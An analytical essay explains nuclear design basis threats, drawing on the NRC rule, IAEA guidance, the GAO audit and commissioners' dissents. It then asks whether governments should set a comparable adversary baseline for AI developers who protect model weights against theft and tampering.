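# Design basis threats: the nuclear security method and its use for AI developers

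## What a design basis threat is

In nuclear security, a design basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a protected facility must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, defines it in *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* as "a general description of the attributes of potential adversaries" who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. Operators, the companies that hold these licenses, need not design against an attack stronger than the one described, which is called a beyond-design-basis threat. Some writers on AI security now want governments to set the duties of AI developers in the same way.

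The operator of a nuclear reactor on a river must assume that a trained and armed team may arrive by boat, that a staff member may let them in, and that a truck bomb may go off at the fence while they come ashore. The plant's defenses must stop that attack. They do not have to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule that gave the threat description its present wording, leaves that to the military and other federal bodies.

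The phrase comes from engineering. Nobody can build a reactor that survives every conceivable earthquake, so engineers and regulators choose one to design for, called the design-basis earthquake. The safety systems must work well enough during and after it for staff to shut the plant down and keep it safe. Engineers treat floods, fires, tornadoes and accidents inside the plant the same way. Specifying the event lets designers calculate the loads the plant must withstand and gives regulators something definite to check.

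A design basis also limits what a plant must be built to withstand. That limit can be wrong, and a plant that meets its design basis can still fail. At Fukushima in 2011, the plant withstood the earthquake, but then a tsunami larger than the designers had allowed for came over the seawall. Many people called this a beyond-design-basis event. Others answered that the design basis for tsunamis had been wrong from the start.

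A design basis threat describes the attacker a plant must be able to defend against, much as a design earthquake describes the shaking a building must withstand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped short of the worst case because "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived." Unlike an earthquake, an attacker studies the target first. In the Commission's exercises, the mock attackers may look at how a plant defends itself and then decide whether to come as one group or several. The description therefore has to cover a range of behavior, while a design earthquake can be a single load.

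### The wording of the American rule

Section 73.1(a) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes two design basis threats, one for radiological sabotage and one for the theft or diversion of weapons-usable material (chiefly plutonium and highly enriched uranium). The two lists of attributes are almost word for word the same. Power reactors must protect against the first threat, while fuel facilities that hold large enough quantities of the material must protect against both.

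Each list begins with an assault from outside, by violence, stealth or deception, diversions included. The attacking force must be assumed capable of four modes of attack:

- a single group coming through one entry point;
- several groups coming through several entry points;
- a mixture of groups and individuals coming through several entry points;
- individuals coming through separate entry points.

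The earlier rule described attackers only as "several persons" for sabotage and "a small group" for theft, phrases that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped in 2007 as too subjective. The new text requires readiness for each mode of attack, so an operator whose plan could beat one large group but not four small ones does not comply.

The attackers are dedicated, well trained, skilled in military tactics, and "willing to kill or be killed." They know enough about the plant to identify the equipment or rooms that matter. The Commission added the words about killing in 2007, but maintained that it had assumed that degree of commitment since its first design basis threats.

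The attackers may also have help from insiders, who can be passive, supplying information, or active, letting people in or out, disabling alarms and communications, or joining the fighting. The old rule described the helper as "a knowledgeable individual"; the Commission deleted "individual" so that the rule would no longer limit the attackers to one helper. The Code of Federal Regulations separately lists "an internal threat" without an outside assault. The old text described this person as an insider, "including an employee (in any position)," and the Commission removed the singular wording here too.

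The Commission removed the upper limit on the attackers' weapons. The attackers used to carry suitable weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy, and now they carry suitable weapons "including" these. The only attribute of the outside force that the Commission left unchanged is its hand-carried equipment, which covers incapacitating agents and explosives for breaking in or for destroying parts of the plant.

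The design basis threat includes vehicles both as transport and as bombs. Before 2007, operators had to plan for a four-wheel-drive land vehicle in both roles. The current text covers land vehicles in general and adds boats. Either kind of vehicle bomb may be part of a coordinated assault, so operators can no longer plan for a bombing and an armed attack only as separate events.

The last item reads, in full, "A cyber attack." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added it to the November 2005 draft after public comment, and explained it as the capability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to modify or destroy data and code, deny access to systems, or stop the equipment that the computers control. That explanation covers the effects of an attack, but the public text contains nothing about the skill, money or patience of the people behind it, which is odd given how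 much detail it gives about armed attackers.

The Code of Federal Regulations exempts some licensees from the vehicle and vehicle-bomb parts of the threat. Others, who store spent fuel under a general license, are exempt only from the waterborne bomb. Research reactors do not have to protect against either design basis threat, because the Commission considers their small stocks of hard-to-handle material a low risk.

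### What the public text leaves out

The published rule gives no number of attackers, no weight of explosive and no list of weapons beyond the example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps these details in its adversary characteristics documents. They contain classified material or Safeguards Information (a legal category of sensitive but unclassified information), and only people with both clearance and a need to know may read them. The Commission bases them largely on intelligence. It can revise them after a periodic threat review without amending the rule, if the changes stay within the scope of the public wording.

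The number of attackers a site must be able to defend against is kept secret because an attacker who knew it would know that one more person would be enough.

The Commission received objections to this arrangement when it asked for comments in 2005 and 2006. Some commenters accused it of making rules in secret, since it could change what mattered without telling the public. Industry commenters wanted the restricted documents made formally part of the rule, so that operators would have a say when they changed. The Commission rejected both objections. It replied that the documents are guidance and not legally enforceable, that the public text contains everything an operator must obey, and that members of the public could argue about numbers of attackers without seeing the official one. It had already shown the drafts to the industry's trade association and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois,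 which had the necessary clearance and, in its judgment, a need to see them.

This is hard to accept as an account of how anyone designs a defense, though it may be right as a matter of administrative law. A security manager deciding how many guards to post needs to know how many attackers to expect, and the phrase "an adversary force" gives no number. The Commission conceded that later changes to the restricted documents could affect operators' security plans and add to their burden. It also stated that the sabotage and theft threats, which are identical as legal requirements, differ in their restricted details. The restricted documents therefore set the size of the attacks, which the public rule describes only by kind.

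### How the description works as a requirement

A design basis threat describes the attacker that a plant's operator must be able to defeat and leaves the operator to decide how. The operator first works out the plant's target sets, which are the combinations of equipment or actions that an attacker would have to disable or prevent together to cause a release of radiation. It then arranges barriers, alarms, procedures and armed guards so that the attacker cannot disable or prevent everything in any one set. The operator writes this into a security plan, which the Commission reviews and approves, and mock attacks test whether the plan works.

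The threat is kept strictly separate from the defense, as several exchanges in the 2007 rule show. One commenter wanted a separate design basis threat for each plant, since terrain and neighbors differ from site to site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that comparable facilities face the same threat and that local differences belong in the plan. Another commenter complained that the rule left out long-lasting fires. The Commission replied that a fire is a result of an attack, not an attribute of the attacker. A third wanted the threat description to require earth banks around storage casks for spent fuel. The Commission said this was also outside the rule's scope, because an earth bank is a defense.

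A checklist of controls instead prescribes specific measures, such as a fence, lighting and a number of guards. An operator who has installed them complies, whether or not they would stop an attacker. American nuclear rules have in practice combined a checklist with a design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) recounts that power reactors must defeat the design basis threat and must also have at least ten armed responders, maintain a set level of lighting, and review their security programs every 24 months.

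That document, a proposed rule from June 2026, would delete many such items, including the ten responders, and leave operators to show by their own analysis that they can defeat the threat "as stated in § 73.1." Most of the physical security rules for power reactors would no longer apply to a plant if its operator could show that the described attacker could not cause a serious release, even with no guards, alarms or staff intervention to stop him. The proposal was written mainly with newer reactor designs in mind.

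In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho K. Nieh defended the change, saying that the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Commission expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and the handling of classified information, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. On the day of the announcement, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accused the Commission of letting plant owners weaken their protection to save money, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026).

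The disagreement is about how well anyone can tell whether a plant would defeat an attack. An inspector can count ten guards, but judging whether seven guards and a better door would stop a given force takes analysis and rehearsal. Yet the same proposal would cut the tactical drills that power reactor operators must run from four a year to two. Reducing fixed requirements would be easier to justify if the proposal also increased testing.

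A design basis threat also differs from an estimate of the probability of attack. Once the regulator has described the attacker, the plant must be ready for that attacker every day, even if the operator can show that an attack is unlikely. In the same way, it must always be ready for its design-basis earthquake, even if one never happens. The government does use statistics earlier, when it decides how large a force to describe. The operator's duty involves likelihood only in the confidence with which the defense must hold. The rules have long called this "high assurance," without giving a number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to write "reasonable assurance," which it has treated as meaning the same since 2016.

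There are good reasons to leave probability out of a design basis threat. Armed attacks on well-protected facilities have been too few to support a reliable estimate of their frequency, which would in any case depend on the defenses, since attackers avoid targets where they expect to fail. When commenters asked for a study of the rule's environmental impact, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined partly because an analysis of the effects of a terrorist attack would be "speculative at best." But without probabilities, a design basis threat doesn't measure the risk that remains, so a government cannot use it to decide whether the next million dollars would do more good at a reactor or at a chemical plant.

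### From 1979 to the present text

Design basis threats have been in the Commission's regulations since 1979, and it has reviewed the threat periodically. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it concluded that parts of the description were too weak, and on April 29, 2003, it strengthened them by order. An order was quicker than a regulation but bound only existing licensees. Operators had to rewrite their security plans. They added guards, patrols and barriers, checked vehicles farther from the plant, and screened employees more thoroughly.

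Congress then required a formal revision through the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission twelve factors to consider, including suicide attacks, attacks from water and air, and help from several employees at once. The Commission published its draft that November, received 919 comments, and issued the final rule on March 19, 2007. The Commission said the rule required little new of plants already running, because it mostly wrote the general content of the 2003 orders into permanent law and extended it to future licensees. The 2007 wording was still in force in July 2026, and the changes proposed that summer would still require a reactor's defenses to meet the design basis threat.

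### Model weights

The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are an AI developer's nearest equivalent to a reactor core. Anyone who copies them out of the developer's control (exfiltration) can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's restrictions. An attacker who secretly alters the model or its training data (model tampering) can make it fail or serve someone else. RAND, an American research institute, sorts possible attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and matches them with five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5.

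## How governments choose the adversary

In nuclear security, the government decides which attacker an operator should plan its defenses against. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, published a detailed guide to the procedure in 2021, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. Governments don't have to follow it, but the agency describes its security guidance as widely applied.

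### From intelligence to a threat assessment

A government first decides which body will lead the work and which others will contribute. Intelligence agencies, the police, the armed forces, the interior and foreign ministries, computer security centers and the nuclear regulator may all have useful information. Together they write a threat assessment, the government's judgment of who might attack and with what means.

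Governments gather secret intelligence, police and customs information, reports of past incidents, and public sources. The IAEA advises them not to rely on any single source, and to look at attacks on other infrastructure for methods that might work against a nuclear site. They should also consider abilities that an attacker could credibly have but has never shown.

The IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider for each possible attacker. Some describe the people, including their motives, persistence, and willingness to risk their lives. Most describe their means, such as numbers, weapons, vehicles, money, computer skills, knowledge of the site, and insiders they might recruit or coerce. The IAEA accepts that evidence on some of these attributes may be missing.

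Analysts weigh each piece of information by asking whether its source is trustworthy and technically competent. Intelligence and police agencies should indicate how much confidence they have in what they pass on. This review often exposes gaps, and the analysts then go back for more information. The finished assessment describes attackers but not specific attacks. Operators and the regulator later work out how those attackers might attack a particular site.

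### From the assessment to a design basis threat

The body the government has put in charge then turns the assessment into a design basis threat. It first identifies the targets where an attack could cause unacceptable radiological harm, and rules out any attackers who could not cause it. It may also rule out attackers who have neither the motive nor the intention, but the IAEA urges caution, since a capable group may seem uninterested only because the intelligence on it is poor. Officials should record why they excluded each attacker so that they can reconsider when new information arrives.

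Governments should not leave an attacker out of the design basis threat just because the plant's existing defenses would stop him. The IAEA's reason is that the operator might then remove those defenses.

Officials sort the remaining attackers into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and give each type a set of attributes. The attributes must be able to occur together in a real group. Officials should not combine the size of the largest group, the weapons of the best-armed one and the computer skills of a third, because no real group has all three.

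Officials then take policy into account. They may assume a stronger attacker than the evidence shows, to allow for gaps in intelligence or for threats that grow over time, or a weaker one because of cost. When they consider cost, the IAEA advises them to weigh the facility's value to society against the harm an attack could do and the cost of preventing it, and to compare that cost with the cost of protecting other dangerous things, such as chemicals or explosives. They also consider the confidence of the public and of neighboring countries, and how to divide responsibility between operator and state.

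Officials can then adjust the description to a particular facility's location, design and local threats. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead holds that comparable facilities face the same threat. Finally, the lead body asks other agencies and affected parties for comments. Operators can explain what defending against a proposed threat would cost them and how it would affect safety, but the lead body makes the decision itself.

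The IAEA supplies a model form for describing the chosen adversary, with one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. Officials enter the number of attackers, whether their funding is low or high, whether they are willing to kill, and whether they are willing to die. A section on computer attacks covers whether the attackers write their own software, can interfere with the supply chain, and can keep attacking over a long period. The public American rule contains none of this detail.

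The regulator passes the finished description to the operators, who base their security plans on it. The IAEA suggests reviewing the assessment and the description regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, and after any event that changes what is known about the threat, including an attack in another country or on a non-nuclear target. When a threat changes too fast for a full review, the authorities should warn operators directly. They can also agree in advance on several alert levels, each with its own additional security measures.

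### The simpler alternative

Using a design basis threat takes skilled people at both the regulator and the operator. For less dangerous material, the IAEA offers a simpler tool, the representative threat statement. It also uses the national threat assessment to describe an attacker, but the process is usually less rigorous, involves fewer organizations, and does not include adapting the description to a particular site.

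The larger difference is that the regulator, not the operator, designs the defenses. It works out the attack scenarios and orders operators to install specific measures. In the purest form of this approach, operators never see any threat information. A hospital with a strong radioactive source might receive only a list of locks, alarms and checks.

The IAEA recommends that governments consider a design basis threat for the theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and for sabotage that could release a lot of radiation. It also suggests considering one for lesser targets when someone is known to intend an attack, when a highly capable group has unknown intentions, or when the intelligence is too thin or doubtful to rely on.

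### The American revision of 2003

*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for a House subcommittee, gives a detailed public account of how the United States chooses the adversary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gathers no intelligence itself. Its threat staff screen reports from other agencies with a standard tool and review the threat twice a year. Even so, the Commission had changed the design basis threat only once before 2001. It added the vehicle bomb after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center from a vehicle and an intruder drove onto a nuclear plant site, both in 1993.

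The orders of April 2003 increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and equipment, and raised the maximum size of the vehicle bomb. Operators had until October 29, 2004, to carry out the new security plans. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, put the cost of all security improvements since September 11 at more than $1.2 billion.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later explained that the staff decided how many attackers to assume by looking at the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years. They kept the few very large attacks in the sample. They also studied the much smaller number of attacks on protected facilities, along with terrorists' training manuals.

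Some commenters thought the number of attackers should be at least 19, the number of hijackers on September 11. The Commission replied that government reports differed on how to count that day's attacks. One described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI described a single act by four teams. According to GAO, the Commission based its number partly on the size of terrorist cells worldwide and partly on its view that several cells would not necessarily attack the same plant. That view matters because September 11 can be counted as one attack by 19 people or as four attacks by four or five people each, and statistics cannot settle which size of attack a reactor should prepare for.

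### GAO's criticism and the Commission's reply

GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" and found that the final number of attackers broadly matched the threat staff's first recommendation, though the weapons did not. The staff had shown a draft to the industry, which argued that some of the weapons would be prohibitively expensive to defend against, or that only an enemy of the United States would use them, which made them the government's responsibility. After meeting with the industry, the staff dropped certain weapons from their recommendations.

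Commission officials told GAO that the staff had changed their minds because of further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable, not because the industry objected. GAO did not claim to have disproved this, but it found that the process made it appear that the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced the design basis threat.

The commissioners then removed two more weapons, though the staff had concluded that attackers could plausibly use them against an American plant. GAO accepted that commissioners may decide what is reasonable to ask of private guards, but objected that they had no explicit criteria for deciding and recommended that they write some.

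In a letter to GAO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) rejected "any implication of arbitrariness." It argued that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' judgment, and that their voting record and instructions to staff already explained the decisions. It also said that it normally drafts a revision before asking the industry for comments. After September 11 it had done both at once to save time, but it said it had since returned to the usual order.

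According to GAO, the threat staff would also no longer seek the industry's views until they had given senior managers their own initial assessment, and a different branch would be the first to evaluate the replies. This is sensible whatever happened in 2003, because it leaves a record of what the analysts thought before anyone told them how much the protection would cost.

Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, an advocacy group, went further than GAO, telling Congress that the audit was "shocking" and showed inappropriate influence by the industry (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). GAO's evidence shows that the staff dropped weapons after the industry objected, but not that they did so because of the objections. The two weapons that the commissioners removed are stronger support for GAO's complaint, because the analysts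 had judged them plausible and there was no published standard for leaving them out.

### The twelve factors and the 2007 rule

While GAO was at work, Congress ordered the revision that led to the 2007 rule. Section 651 of the Energy Policy Act required the Commission to consider twelve factors, but not to include all of them in the rule. The deadline was May 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), and the Commission met it about two months early.

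| Factor listed by Congress | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| The events of September 11, 2001 | Added several modes of attack and attackers willing to die |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats | Added cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents |
| Several coordinated teams with many people | Added multiple groups and entry points; kept the number restricted |
| Help from several employees | Removed the limit of one insider |
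| Suicide attacks | Wrote the willingness to "kill or be killed" into the rule |
| Threats from water and air | Added boats and waterborne bombs; left air attack to other agencies |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Removed the upper limit on weapons; added waterborne bombs |
| Attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added knowledge of which equipment or locations to attack |
| Fires, especially long ones | Treated fire as a result of an attack; dealt with it in separate orders |
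| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Issued a separate order and planned a separate rule |
| Emergency planning around the plant | Dealt with it outside the rule |
| Theft or diversion of nuclear material | Kept a separate design basis threat for theft |

Fires and emergency plans are not attributes of an attacker and, unsurprisingly, changed nothing in the rule. The list reads more like a record of what worried Congress after September 11 than the result of a threat assessment. Its advantage over the Commission's usual process was that the list was public and the Commission had to answer each item publicly.

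### Jaczko's partial dissent

Four of the five commissioners approved the rule, according to the vote sheets in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007). The fifth, Gregory Jaczko, approved it in part and disapproved it in part. He supported the general framework but thought the text was too narrow in two places. Press reports had described attackers overseas using several vehicle bombs, and he wanted the rule to make clear that an operator might face more than one. The rule already covered attackers arriving by land or water, and he wanted it to cover arrival by air too.

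Jaczko was concerned about how the public rule and the restricted documents fit together, and was not accusing his colleagues of ignoring intelligence. Changes to the restricted details must stay within the scope of the public text. If intelligence later showed that terrorists were planning to land by helicopter, the Commission might therefore need another rulemaking before it could tell operators to prepare for that. A broad public text lets the government react faster, but operators and the public learn less from it about what the government expects.

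He also raised the same problem as GAO, that the Commission had no public criteria for deciding which characteristics went into the description of the attacker, and he asked it to adopt a policy. The published votes support him on this. Chairman Dale Klein's comments fill one paragraph and contain no test of what private guards can reasonably handle.

Another commissioner, Edward McGaffigan, defended the rule against four advocacy groups that thought it assumed too weak an attacker. He argued that the Commission could not base the threat on worst-case speculation, and that the police would be more likely to find a large team because its members would have to train together. He added that operators employed about 8,000 security officers at 64 sites, or roughly 25 per shift at each site, and that attackers would probably need several times as many people as were on shift to be confident of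 winning.

McGaffigan's point about training is relevant to choosing the threat, because it concerns what attackers can do without being caught. His point about the guards may well show that the plants were safer than the critics feared, but under the IAEA's guidance it would not affect the choice of attacker. Operators had hired many of those guards to meet the design basis threat, so the guards' strength cannot also be a reason to keep that threat low.

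### Should the guards' limits shape the threat?

The Commission describes the design basis threat as the largest attacker that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Its reason is that the law generally limits private guards to weapons that civilians may own, so it would be unreasonable to require them to beat an attacker who can only be stopped with military weapons.

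Commenters suspected that cost was the real limit on the threat the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had defined. In 1987, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court had ruled that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. The Commission agreed that this was the law and denied that cost had defined the threat. But it also said that its restricted guidance may take account of the relative costs of different ways of meeting the rule, so outsiders can't tell how much cost has mattered. The IAEA is more open about cost, which its procedure accepts as a legitimate reason to assume a weaker attacker.

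Jaczko agreed that the operator's duty had a limit but denied that the limit was financial. He placed it at the point where the government would have to encourage private companies to form paramilitary forces.

Using any such limit to describe a threat is odd, because the official attacker can then become stronger when the guards improve, even if terrorists have not changed. In the draft that the commissioners voted on, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that private guards might gain better capabilities, and that it could then become reasonable to strengthen the design basis threat.

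A comparison with the Department of Energy, which runs nuclear weapons sites and has its own design basis threat, raises the same doubt. In *GAO Report*, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) complained that two privately run plants making fuel for the Navy had to defend against about half as many attackers as Energy Department sites with the same material, and against less lethal weapons. The two plants together could store 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. If this critic's account is right, the difference is hard to explain by the threat, since a thief who wants highly enriched uranium has no reason to bring fewer people when the owner is a private company.

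The limits of private guards should therefore affect what the government requires of the operator, but not its assessment of attackers. That assessment should include every weapon analysts consider plausible. If officials decide that private guards cannot be expected to defend against one of these weapons, they should record the reason and name the public body that will deal with it. Otherwise the weapon could be left out of everyone's plans.

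### The argument for a government baseline in AI

The same choice arises for AI developers. They need an adversary baseline, meaning a statement of the attacker that their protection must withstand, and they could either write it themselves or receive it from the government. The argument for the government runs as follows:

1. Governments know more than developers about the most capable attackers.
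2. Developers cannot get this knowledge on their own.
3. Governments can share it in a form that developers can use.
4. Governments should therefore set the baseline.

The first premise is strongest for the intentions of foreign states. An intelligence service may learn that another country has ordered its spies to steal model weights, how many people it has assigned to the work, and what they have stolen elsewhere. A developer will rarely find this out before the attack.

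Governments have a smaller advantage in knowing the methods of attack. Even in the nuclear field, the IAEA suggests that governments ask companies and technical organizations about computer threats, and notes that operators may have their own information. An AI developer can see attempts to break into its network, and it knows which of its systems hold the weights and who can reach them. If only intelligence officers wrote the baseline, they could describe the attacker well but miss the easiest way into the developer's systems.

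Government knowledge is also incomplete. The IAEA warns that defenses designed only against known threats may fail against future ones. In 2006 officials told GAO that they knew of no specific plan to attack an American nuclear plant, yet the planners of September 11 had originally considered nuclear plants as targets. A lack of reports about a kind of theft is therefore weak evidence that nobody is attempting it. This is less of a problem for a baseline that adds a margin for what intelligence has missed, as the IAEA recommends, than for one that only lists known attackers.

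The second premise is only partly true. Developers can hire former intelligence officers, buy reports from security companies, and share information with each other, but they cannot check their guesses against secret intelligence. They may therefore prepare for the wrong attacker without knowing it.

Even a developer that knew everything the government knows would have a reason to choose a weaker attacker, because defending against a stronger one costs more and slows its work. The nuclear industry had trained security staff and access to restricted documents, and it still pressed the Commission to take weapons off the list. This suggests that the best argument for a government baseline has less to do with secret knowledge than with the fact that developers pay for their own defenses. The usual argument leaves this out, and its conclusion does not follow without it, because if developers lacked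 only information, the government could brief them and let them decide.

### Who could read the baseline?

The third premise causes the most practical trouble. Restricting threat details is workable at a power plant because a fairly small security department does most of the planning. At an AI developer, the safety of the weights also depends on the engineers who write the software for training and running models. Some of them are foreign citizens, and the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens.

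A developer could get security clearances for a small team and have it turn the baseline into instructions for everyone else. That would keep the baseline secret, but the other engineers would not know the reasons for the rules. An engineer who does not know that the attacker may have a helper inside the company could remove a second approval step to save time, and the cleared team might not notice.

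Suppliers are harder still, because many of their employees will never have clearances and some of the companies are foreign. The IAEA's list of threats to consider includes hardware and software that attackers have altered before delivery, so an attacker may get in through a chip maker, a cloud company or a data center builder. Suppliers can meet a specific requirement, such as a rule on who may handle a part, without knowing the reason for it, but they cannot judge whether a different part or a cheaper process would be just as safe against an attacker they are not allowed to know about.

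A government can get around this with a representative threat statement, in which it keeps its description of the attacker secret and publishes the security measures that follow from it. Bills proposed in Congress would have the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, write an AI security playbook that could work this way. If the playbook contained only recommended defenses, engineers and suppliers without security clearances could use it. But developers could not use it to check whether a new design would stop the same attacker, and AI systems may change faster than the agency can update it.

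Governments will not share some intelligence with developers in any form. An agency may know about a flaw in common software only because it uses the flaw for its own spying, and warning developers could reveal the secret. More ordinary facts are easier to share. An agency can tell a developer to expect a patient, well-funded attacker with help from an insider without revealing how the government learned this.

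### Secret and public parts

A government could keep the whole baseline secret so that attackers would not learn how strong the defenses are meant to be. Customers, independent researchers and most legislators would not know either, so they could not argue that the chosen attacker was too weak. Secrecy has this drawback even in the American nuclear system, which publishes part of its design basis threat. GAO observed that the Commission has had difficulty calming concerns about security at the plants because it keeps the details from the public.

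A government could instead publish a general description and keep the sensitive details in a restricted annex, as the Commission does. For an AI developer, the public part could cover the kinds of attacker, what they want, whether they have help from insiders, and whether they can tamper with the supply chain. Uncleared engineers and foreign suppliers could read it. The annex could contain specific techniques, current intelligence, and any flaws the government is willing to disclose to cleared staff.

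Governments could probably publish more of an AI baseline than of a nuclear one. A foreign intelligence service gains little from reading that a developer must be able to resist foreign intelligence services, whereas a team planning to attack a reactor gains a lot from learning how many attackers it is defended against. The dangerous information is what the AI baseline leaves out, because an attacker who learned from the annex that developers need not prepare for a certain technique would know to use it.

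A public text with an annex is also easier to keep current if the public text is broad enough. The government could revise the annex as soon as new intelligence arrived, while changes to the public text went through open comment. Jaczko's objection applies here, because if the public text mentioned only attacks over the internet, the government could not use the annex to add a bribed technician.

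Even a quick revision helps only if the developer can act on it. Replacing software may take days, but rebuilding a data center takes far longer. For new nuclear facilities, the IAEA suggests that governments consider designing against a stronger attacker than the current assessment describes, since improvements cost more once a facility is running. The same reasoning would apply to a data center's walls, wiring and hardware.

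## Where the operator's duty ends and the state's begins

The operator's duty ends at the largest attacker that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat. In its 2007 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it shares responsibility for defending important facilities with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, other federal agencies and the police.

The Commission expected guards to respond to any attack, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness" once an attack exceeded what they had prepared for. The limit on the operator's duty therefore applies to what it must plan, buy and rehearse beforehand.

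Several commenters asked the Commission to mark exactly where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. Some argued that if private guards cannot stop an air attack on the plants, the government must take over protecting them. The Commission answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable." It preferred joint planning with the police and other agencies, so that a plant would get all the available help in as many kinds of emergency as possible.

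The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the use of federal guards at reactors. It had no authority to federalize the guard forces or send in the military, and Congress had not chosen to do either. Its main practical objection was that federal guards and reactor staff would answer to different superiors, although both would be responsible for reactor safety during an attack.

An unclear boundary between the operator's duty and the state's does more harm before an attack, when each agency can easily assume that another has bought the equipment and trained the people to stop a stronger attacker. It does little harm once an attack has begun, since everyone within reach should help.

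### Enemies of the United States

An older regulation, section 50.13 of title 10, also exempts operators from adding design features or other measures to protect against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. The government adopted it in 1967, when some people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. A federal appeals court upheld it in *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), a case against the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors.

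People often confuse this exemption with the limit of the design basis threat. Some commenters on the 2007 rule asked why an organization like al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy of the state, since it seemed to fit the Commission's earlier description of such enemies. Industry commenters argued that any increase in the design basis threat would conflict with section 50.13.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that section 50.13 depends on who the attackers are, while the design basis threat depends on what they can do. The main purpose of section 50.13 was to excuse private owners from defending against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. A plant would already have to be able to stop a small team with rifles, even if a foreign government had sent it. A private group with anti-tank missiles could be beyond the design basis threat even though it is not an enemy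 state.

This is the more usable test, because guards can't find out during an attack who sent the attackers. But the attackers' identity still matters when officials choose which capabilities to include. The Commission's staff based the size of the attacking force on terrorist attacks, so the sample barely reflected a foreign state's capabilities. In a proposal to ease the handling of restricted security documents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) referred to "the design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors."

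### Deliberate aircraft attack

The Commission's test is hardest to apply to a hijacked airliner. In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group, petitioned for shields that could withstand the impact of a jumbo jet to be built around reactors. The shields, which it called "beamhenges", would be made of steel beams and cables and stand some distance from the buildings, to break up an aircraft before it hit them. About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule supported these or similar barriers.

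The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left aircraft out of the design basis threat because stopping one takes military weapons, such as ground-based missiles. It added that a company would need time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and to get permission to fire, and that a missile could damage the surrounding community.

Instead, the Commission decided that federal agencies would try to stop the aircraft and operators would limit the damage if it hit. In February 2002 it had already ordered operators to work out how they would use equipment they had or could easily get to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel cool after losing large parts of the plant to fire or explosion. Inspections in 2002 and 2003 found that the plants' preparations differed significantly. The Commission then wrote further guidance, inspected every plant again in 2005, and ordered additional measures in June 2006.

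The Commission also ordered detailed engineering studies of a limited number of plants. They found that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health, and they indicated that staff would have time to act even if it did. In March 2006 the Commission held a tabletop exercise with Homeland Security, the FBI and the military to confirm who would do what.

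The argument about military weapons justifies leaving missiles to the military. It does not cover a beamhenge, which is a kind of fence, because a private company can build one. The Commission rejected the barriers because it considered the measures for limiting damage already sufficient. That may be right, but it is an engineering claim, and the public evidence for it came from studies of only some of the plants.

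The government's part of the arrangement was also fairly general. It was mostly aviation security, such as reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and passenger screening, which protects every possible target. The Federal Aviation Administration also "strongly" advised pilots to stay away from the plants. None of these measures is a promise to intercept an aircraft heading for a particular reactor.

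In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the rule's omission of air attacks. The court had to decide whether the Commission had acted within its discretion, so the ruling does not show that barriers would have been a waste of money.

### Counting on the police

The government can also shift work from operators to the state without changing the attacker that operators must plan for. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025), the Commission had until then read its rules to mean that operators could not count police help toward defeating the design basis threat. Operators had to make agreements with the police where practicable, but their own guards had to be able to defeat the threat alone.

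In January 2025 the Commission proposed a new reading of the same rules, under which an operator could count the police as part of its defense if it calculated a "security bounding time" for its site. This is the time, from the start of an attack, that the police and the plant need to carry out their joint plan, stop the attackers from interfering, and finish whatever staff must do to prevent damage to the fuel.

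Suppose an attack disables a plant's pumps and the fuel would start to overheat after eight hours. If the police can clear the site in four hours and the staff then need two hours to connect a spare pump, the security bounding time is six hours, which leaves two hours to spare. The guards would still have to keep the attackers away from anything whose loss would damage the fuel sooner.

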